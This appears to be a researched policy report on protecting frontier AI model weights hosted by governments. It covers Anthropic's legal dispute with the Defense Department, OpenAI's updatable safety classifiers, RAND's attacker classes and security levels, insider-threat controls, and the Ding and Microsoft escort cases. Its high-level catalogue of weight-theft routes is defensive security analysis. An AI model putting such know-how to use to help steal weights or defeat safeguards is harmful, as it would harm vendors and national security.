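The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The judge saw no reason to infer a plan for sabotage from an open argument over contract terms, and held that Hegseth's actions and the president's order were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

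Less than a month later, on 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other label by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018, which the majority read as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by observing that the company shapes Claude through training and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning that the military will always need new versions from Anthropic.

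This is a better argument than the one about secret access, but it would apply to any closed-model vendor that trains a new version, because training shapes how that version behaves. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being named a threat to national security.

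The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different laws, and the appeals court said it did not disagree with the California judge's reading of the narrower law. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

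### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 28 February, the day after the president's order against Anthropic. Under it, OpenAI has more continuing involvement than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers in its safety software, which are programs that flag requests or answers that seem to break a rule.

OpenAI says that these classifiers let it check for itself whether the department is respecting its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department will not get a version of the model without safety training. In the same post, it criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. This criticism is partly fair to Claude Gov. Anthropic admits that it has no technical means of enforcing its policy on the department, but it still trains the model to behave in certain ways.

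OpenAI's description comes from a post defending a controversial deal. The government had a chance to test Anthropic's description in court, but nobody has tested OpenAI's that way. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its classifiers can block a request or only report it, how reports leave a classified network, or who must approve an update. The cloud company might have custody of the weights while OpenAI maintains the classifiers.

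OpenAI's arrangement has a clear advantage for repairs. If users discover a way around the safeguards, the company can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Anthropic would have to produce a replacement model, or ask the host to make a change, and then wait for the tests. A fault in the weights themselves would require a new model under either arrangement.

Security involves more of a tradeoff. The department has to guard whatever route OpenAI uses to update its software and trust the people who use it. Anthropic's arrangement has no such route, so a break-in at Anthropic's offices wouldn't by itself give anyone control of a deployed Claude. But Anthropic would be poorly placed to notice if someone misused Claude or copied its weights from the host's machines, and would depend on the host to detect and report it.

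The department called Anthropic a risk for having a veto, although Anthropic couldn't stop a running model, yet it then let OpenAI keep software running around its model and decide how that software works. The contract terms explain much of this difference. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", with limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy, while Anthropic insisted on two limits of its own. The department seems to have cared more about who decides what is allowed than about who can access the computers. But if the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" stands, a vendor that updates live safeguards would seem to fit it at least as well as Anthropic did.

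The cloud-only promise covers this one agreement with the Defense Department. Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, and its copy of o3 arrived in a briefcase. The laboratory didn't say in its announcement whether OpenAI runs or updates any classifiers on Venado.

### Suspending a model

Claude's removal from government shows that the organisation running a portal or network can turn off a model without the vendor's help, even when the vendor can't do so itself. On 27 February GSA told agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and Homeland Security officials gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems within about a week.

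Those steps mostly blocked access and left the weights in place, so they were also easy to reverse. The California court suspended the government's orders on 26 March. Agencies could still lawfully choose other suppliers, so the injunction did not guarantee that Claude would return to USAi.

The department wanted Claude removed from its classified networks, but not immediately. Hegseth directed Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and in early March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products from all systems and networks. That period ended at the start of September, so the removal was already overdue when Michael gave his figure of 90 per cent on 10 September. Vincent reported that Michael expected the rest to be finished by the end of the month.

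Contractors had to act too, because many had built Claude into products they sold to the department. Hegseth's post had barred them from any dealings with Anthropic, but *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the formal letter was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts. A contractor might therefore have to remove Claude from a military product but could keep it in products for other customers.

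Custody worked in the government's favour during those six months. Anthropic could not withdraw the installed copies of Claude, so the department could keep running them during their legal fight. Anthropic had offered to help with an orderly handover, so nobody found out what a less cooperative vendor might have tried. If Anthropic had been running the model on its own machines, the department would have depended on that cooperation, or on a court or the Defense Production Act to compel it.

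### Ownership, licence and possession

A vendor that delivers its model weights normally still owns them. The customer gets a licence to use them on stated terms, and either the customer or another party holds the files. With Claude Gov, ownership, licence and possession were split among different parties. Anthropic owned the weights, the companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and the machines were outside Anthropic's control. When a licence ends, the customer loses the right to run the model, but this does not remove the files from the machines that hold them.

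Under its procurement rules, the Defense Department has traditionally accepted the licence that a seller of commercial software offers the public, as long as the licence complies with federal law and meets the department's needs. For software developed specially for the government, the department's rights depend largely on who paid for the development. The government would therefore get only a licence to a frontier model that a company trained with its own money.

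Control is less straightforward for models adapted for the military. If a vendor adjusts its weights using government money or data, both sides may have a claim to the result, and the data may make the adjusted weights too sensitive to leave the government site. The rules were developed for programs and technical documents, so lawyers could also disagree about which of these weights most resemble. A careful contract would settle this in advance.

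The department's current policy is much firmer on permitted uses. Hegseth directed officials in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. This wording widens what the government may do with a model but does not make the government its owner. It also does not specify where the weights may be stored or how many copies the host may make.

The published contract terms also mostly cover use. OpenAI has released clauses on weapons, surveillance and domestic law enforcement, and a later addition under which intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and none of them covers custody of the weights, a right to inspect the host's security, payment if someone steals the files, or deletion when the contract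 ends.

Anthropic's case made more documents public. The government filed its whole administrative record on the open docket, including months of emails in which Michael and Amodei traded draft wording. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two men were arguing about what the military could do with Claude. The judge doesn't mention any terms on audits, lost weights or deletion. Los Alamos announced its arrangement with OpenAI without giving contract terms. These contracts may well contain such provisions, since any competent lawyer for a vendor would ask for them, but an outsider can't tell how strong they are.

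Liability for loss is probably the hardest term to negotiate. The theft of a model could cost its vendor far more than the government pays to use it. The government, as host, would be reluctant to accept unlimited liability for a file whose value only the vendor can estimate. A right of audit would help the vendor prevent a loss, but if the system is classified, the government would have to give the vendor's inspectors access to it.

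### Return and destruction

A host can return a drive containing the weights and still have other copies of the model. When a contract ends, the vendor therefore needs the host to delete every copy, including backups, spare copies on other machines and any files left over from installation. The host needs a reliable record of where those copies are, because it can only erase them, or make them unreadable by destroying a key, if it knows about them.

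The order to remove Anthropic's products from all Defense Department systems seems to cover the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an order with a deadline for removal, but its description includes no certificate of destruction or confirmation to Anthropic. Michael's progress report in September covered work that had moved to other models. That doesn't show whether the weights were removed, because staff can move all their work to ChatGPT while Claude's files remain on a disk.

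The department might also have reasons to keep a copy for a while. Investigators who wanted to know why Claude gave a particular answer during an operation would need the same version to try to reproduce it. Officials might want a fallback until the replacement had proved reliable, and government lawyers are usually wary of deleting anything that bears on a lawsuit. These are sensible reasons for delay, but keeping the copy would leave a valuable file on a system that fewer people were monitoring.

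Neither Michael's published remarks nor the two rulings specify what happened to the installed copies of Claude. Anthropic may have received private assurances, but it told the courts that it can't log in to the department's systems, so it can't look for the files itself.

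## Who might steal weights, and RAND's five security levels

A vendor that can't inspect a host's machines needs another way to judge whether its weights are safe there. The usual starting point is RAND's 2024 report, which sorts possible thieves into five classes by their resources and proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class. RAND wrote it for AI companies that guard their own weights, so a government that holds several companies' weights has to adapt the levels, and they fit some hosting arrangements badly.

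### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked at one. The others were national security officials, security experts from other companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The 18 with AI company experience gave RAND good information about how those companies work, but current staff also have an interest in which security measures are considered reasonable.

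The researchers listed routes for stealing weights and kept a route if they found evidence of it in real attacks, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had stayed secret. The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, commented on draft scores, and argued about them in workshops. The scores are therefore informed judgements, not measured success rates. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

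### Five classes of attacker

RAND's operational capacity (OC) classes describe operations rather than the people or countries behind them. A state capable of the most ambitious operation will use much cheaper ones against most of its targets.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
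| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups attacking low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
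| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities |

States have advantages over rich criminal groups besides money. Attackers in the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, can intercept communications and act under legal cover. RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company with a valuable model could reasonably expect to be the target of one. OC5 operations are much rarer.

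OC3 combines two unlike kinds of attacker, insiders and criminal groups. An insider may have little money or skill but starts with access, while a criminal group has money and skill but starts without access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. On a government platform, the possible insiders include the host's administrators as well as the vendor's own staff.

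The table may already understate what small groups can do. Nevo, who led RAND's report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Thiergart (2025) reports in *Security*, a conference talk, that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. RAND's definitions can allow for this, because they compare an operation to the work of a certain number of people. One hacker whose AI tools do the work of ten experts would count as OC3. But many more people could then mount an OC3 operation than RAND had in mind.

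### What attackers can do with more resources

RAND found 38 routes to the weights and grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing login credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- exploiting weaknesses particular to AI
- gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach
- getting physical access to equipment
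- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The imagined target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so the scores don't describe a military network. An attack counted as successful even if it only brought the thief closer to the weights, so a score of 5 doesn't mean the attacker has a more than 80 per cent chance of stealing them.

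Extra resources help attackers much more in some categories than in others. All five human intelligence routes score 1 for OC1 and OC2, the two weakest classes of attacker, and 5 for OC5, the strongest. The four ways of undermining an access-control system also score 1 for OC1 and OC2, but only 2 to 4 for OC5. On these estimates, a leading state would find it easier to exploit a company's people than to defeat its access controls, so even a host with excellent computer security has to worry about whom it employs.

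RAND counts eight routes in its main text that are feasible for states but out of reach for OC1 to OC3, and "about a dozen" in its summary. On either count, most of the 38 routes are open to someone with fewer resources than a state.

Each score refers to a single attempt. Suppose that ten unconnected groups each have a 10 per cent chance of success against the same host. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

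1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

A route that scores only 1 can therefore still matter if the target is attractive enough. RAND also thought its scores might be too low, since most operations by well-resourced states never become public and attackers keep inventing new methods. The experts disagreed far more about what OC4 and OC5, the attackers a government host has most reason to fear, could do than about the weaker classes.

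RAND also warns that heavy spending on one category doesn't make up for neglect in another, because a thief needs only one path. An extra copy of the weights in a less secure place can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

### The five levels

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also adopted everything in SL1 and SL2.

SL1 should stop amateurs. The company restricts which employees can reach the weights, logs their access, encrypts the files, and installs software updates within a few weeks. It keeps most copies with an ordinary cloud provider, whose guarded data centres provide much of the protection. RAND considered this level easy to achieve but adequate only against the most trivial attackers.

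SL2 is meant to protect against professional hackers who make a moderate effort or who attack whatever they find open. The company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, gives staff physical security keys for logging in, pays an outside firm to test its defences, and has a qualified team on call at all hours. These measures are ordinary, but applying all of them everywhere is hard, and one neglected system may be enough for an attacker. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND described as one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

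At SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the company has to assume that an attacker already has some access. It stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people be able to make a copy, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. The company screens its staff and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems. It also keeps two independent layers of defence, so that each should hold even if the other fails completely. The security team should have at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the company's headcount if that is more.

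SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. The weights are kept on physically separate equipment, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave and, where available, confidential computing. Nobody may bring a phone near that equipment. The security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of state attackers, and it can overrule product managers. The company also vets its investors. RAND expected these measures to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than those at lower levels. It also suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't meet the storage requirements, though a more specialised one might.

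SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, behind armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone. The number of independent layers of defence rises to eight. If staff can repair a broken service only by breaking a security rule, the service stays down.

An isolated network can't serve the public, so RAND proposed a sealed device for models in everyday use. It would hold the weights and run the model, but its hardware would have no way to release the weights. RAND knew of no such device. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, and that some of the work could take years. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations.

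RAND advised companies to get one level working well before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take years to prepare. It also stressed that the levels are benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company might achieve a level's purpose by other means, or adopt every listed measure but do some of them badly. RAND doesn't inspect companies or award levels, so a company that says it is at SL3 is giving its own opinion, whereas a FedRAMP authorisation is a formal government decision. RAND's SL4 measures include the controls of FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level, but only as one item in a long list.

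### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest level into a specification. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to the document, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

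The draft, version 0.1, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's entries have blanks for each organisation to complete. An overlay fills in some of those blanks and adds guidance without changing the original wording. One control, for example, lets the organisation decide what qualification people need to enter a facility without an escort. The overlay requires the highest of five grades of staff vetting and adds that two authorised people must be present at all times.

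Thiergart and colleagues do this for 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families. Two families, supply-chain risk and the protection of systems and communications, account for 20 of the 43. They chose measures that a company can't add quickly, mostly concerning buildings, hardware and staff.

The buildings would follow some of the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive secrets. They would have shielding against stray electronic signals, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code required them. Inside, the company would run an air-gapped network and keep the weights in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only software that the company had tested and digitally signed.

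The AI chips would have to hide data from the computers that control them. Companies need to tell chipmakers about such features during the design stage. The authors aren't sure that suitable chips will arrive in time.

Staff vetting may be an even harder problem. A private company can check public records and interview referees, but it can't do everything that a government clearance investigation can. The authors wonder whether any private vetting would be enough against a top-priority state operation. They also propose that a company's own chief security officer or site security manager should accredit its buildings, but they list whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question. Rival vendors and governments would both have good reason to doubt a company's self-certification.

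The draft is therefore useful mainly as a list of things to start early. It covers only part of what SL5 would need. The authors plan to build the complete version on the Defense Department's IL6, which suggests that they regard IL6 as a good foundation for SL5 but not enough on its own.

### What guarding the weights leaves exposed

A company can keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose the knowledge used to make them. In the July 2026 RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues apply the earlier method to this knowledge. They use "algorithmic insight" to mean a new technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, such as a way of cleaning training data or a method that lets a finished model run on fewer chips.

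Weights are large files in known places, while an insight may be a few lines of code and can exist at once in a document, on a laptop and in the heads of everyone who uses it. An employee can give one away in conversation without meaning to. The paper lists 44 routes for stealing insights, in the same nine categories. Six of the routes are new, mainly because people can communicate an idea but not a terabyte of numbers.

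Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts rated threats involving people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores, by contrast, human intelligence was nearly useless to the two weakest classes. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the newer report puts more weight on careless staff and former employees, and the researchers collected the scores differently. But it makes sense that an amateur could learn an idea from a talkative engineer but couldn't steal the weights.

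The two kinds of theft also pay off differently. A thief with the weights can run the model at once. An insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it may improve every model they train afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. This could be worth a great deal to a rival laboratory or a state. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That works out at:

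2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times less computing power each year

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few employees know the whole of an important technique. The paper defines five insight security levels that match the levels for weights and add to them. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The upper levels would be painful because they restrict where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to, and much of a research team's value comes from its members talking to each other.

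Government hosting exposes some of this knowledge too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it, so a vendor that delivers the weights may also be delivering insights. Insights also include methods for running a model efficiently, some of which the host's engineers may need to know to keep the service working. Engineers who install both ChatGPT and Grok could learn something about how each company works and pass it on without copying a file. Having a different team install each model might prevent this, but keeping the models on separate machines wouldn't.

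### Where companies stand now

Companies don't publish enough about their security for an outsider to place them on RAND's scale. The best available assessment is a personal estimate that Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave in the May 2025 talk. Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some others were much further behind.

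Thiergart works with these companies' security staff and is probably better informed than most outsiders. But the Task Force exists to promote stronger security, and the estimate is a year and a half old and came without a method or company names. Companies may well have improved since then. They are unlikely to have reached SL5, because in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still described it as a goal for 2028 or 2029 and asked whether the necessary chips would exist.

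If the estimate was about right, most vendors in 2025 could not count on stopping a standard operation by a capable intelligence agency. A government host therefore doesn't need perfect security to be at least as safe as the vendor's own data centre, and a vendor at SL2 cannot reasonably insist that the host meet SL4.

### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

Some security experts think SL5 is unattainable. RAND's interviewees disagreed widely about state attackers. At the extremes, some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

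The sceptics have a good argument. A model in use is harder to protect than a file that can stay locked in a vault, because its weights are loaded into chips every day, often at several sites, and people have to maintain those machines. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the chips have to work on unencrypted numbers at some point. A state with 1,000 skilled people and several years to try has to succeed only once. Formal levels also mostly measure whether people follow a policy, and if the policy has a gap, the weights can be stolen even when everyone follows it perfectly.

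RAND accepted much of this. It said that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But it argues that the defender doesn't need certainty. SL5 is supposed to stop most top-priority operations, and even the strongest states can run only a handful of these at once. Delaying a theft also helps, because newer models keep overtaking older ones. Thiergart similarly argues that companies can at least make an attack far more expensive.

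RAND also offers a precedent for its proposed device. The organisations at the root of the internet's system for verifying websites keep their secret keys in sealed hardware that uses a key without revealing it, and the device would treat weights in the same way. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a key is tiny, whereas a frontier model spreads across many chips that have to exchange data very quickly. Nevo has since proposed a national sprint towards SL5, which would put more public effort into such problems.

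Nobody can promise to keep a working model from a top-priority state operation, as sceptics argue. Nobody has built an SL5 system for a frontier model, so none has been shown to survive an attack. But this objection applies only to the highest class of attacker. Vendors and governments still have reason to meet SL3 or SL4, because criminals, insiders and routine intelligence operations are much more common.

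### Applying the levels to a government host

RAND left out what governments should do, but it covered models that run on a customer's premises. For SL5, it expected the customer to receive the weights inside sealed devices, which would keep protecting them from the customer's administrators. By contrast, a locked briefcase like the ones OpenAI's representative took to Los Alamos protects the weights only until someone opens it.

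Below SL5, RAND's rules on third parties are hard to reconcile with government hosting. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights. At SL4, the company must never let third parties reach the weights or the equipment around them. Under a literal reading, a vendor at SL3 would drop below that level as soon as it delivered its model to a laboratory or a cloud company. Yet RAND names AWS GovCloud as an example of a cloud suitable for SL3, and AWS is a third party to every vendor except Amazon.

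The most sensible reading is that a host may hold the weights if it becomes part of the protected system and meets the same requirements. RAND says that any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must have security that matches the company's own. Someone then has to check the host's security, which is difficult for a vendor whose employees can't enter the building. The host's administrators would also have to count toward the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights, and a vendor with several government hosts could reach that limit quickly.

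RAND is clearer about shared equipment. At SL3, the machines that store weights can't be shared with other organisations. At SL4, a cloud provider must give the organisation's hardware at least a room of its own. For the four degrees of sharing described earlier, this means:

| What the vendors share | Compatible with SL3? | Compatible with SL4? |
|---|---|---|
| A login portal | Yes, if the portal holds no weights | Yes, if the portal holds no weights |
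| A cloud | Yes, if each vendor has its own machines | Only if each vendor's machines have their own room |
| A cluster | Possibly, if each vendor has its own machines | Not if the machines share a room |
| A single machine | No | No |

These are minimum conditions, and a platform would also have to meet all the other measures. Officials haven't published enough about GenAI.mil or the classified networks to place them in the table. The Energy Department's plan for a common pool of computing would need careful design to satisfy even the SL3 rule.

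The table also assumes that "organisation" means the vendor. RAND had in mind a company that owns the weights and controls the room they are in. On a government host, the vendors own the weights, but the agency or its cloud provider controls the room. An agency could put ChatGPT and Grok side by side and truthfully say that one organisation owns all the hardware. OpenAI and SpaceX could each object that the neighbouring machine runs a competitor's software. RAND's benchmarks don't settle this disagreement, and they offer little guidance on an administrator with full rights over both models.

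Thiergart and colleagues don't settle it either, because they wrote for AI companies' own sites. They leave open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer would largely determine whether several vendors could reach SL5 in one government data centre.

In some respects, a classified government site is closer to their design than a vendor's commercial service is. The site may have an isolated network, guards and staff with government clearances, while the commercial service has to stay connected to its customers. These protections have limited value when the vendor also sells the same model to the public. A thief who wanted o3's weights, for example, could have tried to steal a less protected copy elsewhere instead of the one at Los Alamos.

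Putting several models on one host also gives an attacker more to gain. A state that wouldn't mount an OC5 operation to steal one company's model might do so to steal three. Competitors are hard to classify because RAND puts industrial espionage in OC3 and assumes that outside attackers start with no access, but a rival vendor may already have staff and software on the same platform.

RAND's scale gives even less guidance on theft by the host government. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret, and it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services act against domestic targets. SL4 security on the government's machines would help keep other states out, but it would not stop the government from copying the files, which the vendor has already given it.

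## Insiders with legitimate access, human and AI

The people who install a model, keep its machines running and fix it when it breaks can sometimes get access to the weights. RAND ranks such insiders alongside criminal groups as a threat. On a platform that hosts several vendors' models, one employee may have access to all of them, and some of the people working nearby are employed by the vendors' competitors.

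### Who needs access to what

Hosts don't publish lists of who holds which accounts, but the work itself suggests what each group would normally need.

| Group | Access it plausibly needs | Models it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's engineers | Installing their own model, diagnosing faults and updating safety software. After delivery they may have no access at all, as with Claude Gov. | Their own |
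| The cloud company's administrators | Maintaining machines, storage and networks, and moving deployments between machines | Potentially every model on the hardware they run |
| Government staff | For most, sending prompts. A few approve accounts, review logs or administer agency-owned machines. | Users can query every model on the menu but can't copy any. Administrators may be able to reach all the weights. |
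| Contractors | Whatever their job requires, from building a model into a product to running a whole laboratory | One model or all of them, depending on the job |
| Rival vendors' cleared personnel | The same as the first group, for their own model | Nobody else's, unless isolation fails or the host gives them a shared administrator account |

Few people with an account on a government platform pose a threat to the weights. Someone who picks ChatGPT from the GenAI.mil menu, for example, can send it prompts but can't access the weight files. The risk comes from people who can read those files or give themselves permission to.

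A few common kinds of account could give access to several vendors' models. An administrator of the management software can start or move any workload. Whoever runs the login system can create accounts and grant rights, sometimes including rights they don't hold themselves. Storage and backup staff manage the disks that hold the model files, and security staff often have broad permission to inspect systems so they can investigate break-ins. A platform would be hard to run without these people, and their work doesn't depend on which company's model is on which machine.

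Separate accounts for each vendor, like those on AWS's Bedrock, don't remove the insider risk, because the host runs all of them. What the host's administrators can access depends on the other controls it builds into the system.

### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with classified information up to a certain level. Investigators look at factors such as foreign ties, debts, criminal conduct and past carelessness with secrets to judge whether the person might betray the country or give in to pressure to do so. The need-to-know rule limits cleared people to the information their job requires, so a scientist with a Top Secret clearance isn't allowed to read a weapon design out of curiosity.

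Neither rule settles a conflict of interest between companies. Investigators would have little reason to refuse a clearance to an engineer who used to work at OpenAI, owns shares in Google and has a job offer from SpaceX, because none of this suggests disloyalty to the United States. But Anthropic could reasonably object if that engineer administered the machines that held Claude.

The need-to-know rule applies to classified information, but a vendor's weights are probably only a trade secret. The host therefore has to extend the rule to them, for example by keeping a separate list of authorised people for each vendor's files. It could also ask staff to declare their past employers, shareholdings and talks about new jobs, and deny those who have recently left a vendor access to a competitor's model.

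These restrictions would be expensive because few engineers have both a clearance and experience running frontier models, and many of those who do will have worked for one of the companies on the platform. A host could reasonably apply the restrictions strictly to anyone who can read the storage and relax them for staff who work on the login page.

### Splitting up sensitive tasks

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. If the host needs another copy of a model, one person can request it, a second can approve it, and a third, who reports to a different manager, can check the record afterwards. Two-person approval enforces part of this in software by blocking the copy until another authorised person agrees.

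A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that 20 people can copy the weights, the most that RAND allows at SL3, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal them in a given year. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. The chance that at least one of them is willing is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent

The chance that at least two are willing is:

1 − 0.99^20 − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 per cent

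The two would also have to find each other. In practice the rule is weaker, because busy people approve a trusted colleague's request without reading it. It therefore works best for rare events. Copying a full set of weights should be rare, so a delay of an hour does little harm, but restarting a crashed service is routine, and people would soon sign off on every restart automatically.

Activity logs record which account did what and when, and monitoring means checking those records quickly enough to act on them. The administrators who can reach the weights shouldn't be able to edit the logs. On a shared platform, the host also has to decide who may read the logs. Logs from the machines that run ChatGPT could reveal how heavily customers use it and how OpenAI operates it, so the host can't give every vendor the whole record. Each vendor would need its own portion and, on a classified system,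 cleared staff to read it.

### The Google engineer

The clearest public case of an insider stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

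Ding took designs and documentation for Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The Justice Department doesn't list any model weights among the material he took. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller,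 *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The maximum was ten years in prison for each theft count.

*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the US had sanctioned five entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

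Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding went on copying for most of a year. Weights would have been harder to take this way, because monitoring has a much better chance of catching such a large transfer. Two thousand pages would normally fit in well under a gigabyte, less than a thousandth of the size of a 1-terabyte model.

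Ding's case did not involve a government platform, but his Chinese business ties are the sort of thing clearance investigators look for. If he had been negotiating with Microsoft instead, they would have had little reason to worry, although Google would still have lost its secrets to a competitor. The prosecution also took two and a half years from indictment to sentence, by which time newer models would have surpassed a stolen one.

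### Microsoft's escorted engineers

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems handled data up to IL5, the grade that all three products on GenAI.mil now hold. The department requires people with access to such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this with "digital escorts", US citizens with clearances who acted as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the systems.

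An engineer in China would file a maintenance request, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call, the engineer sent the commands, and the escort entered them. Microsoft could therefore say that its foreign staff had no direct access to the department's systems.

Microsoft's use of escorts was in effect a two-person rule, but the escort often couldn't judge what the engineer was doing. One contractor advertised escort jobs paying from $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and particular technical skills listed as "nice to have". An escort told ProPublica that people got the job "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China. Under federal guidance on supervised maintenance, escorts were already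 supposed to be technically qualified as well as cleared.

Microsoft defended the arrangement by pointing to the escorts' training and an internal review of requests, and a former vice-president said audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. The contractor said it assessed candidates' technical skills. The escort was confident that someone would eventually notice a malicious change, but had "no idea" whether they would notice before it did damage. Noticing the theft of model weights afterwards is nearly useless, because nobody can recall the stolen copy.

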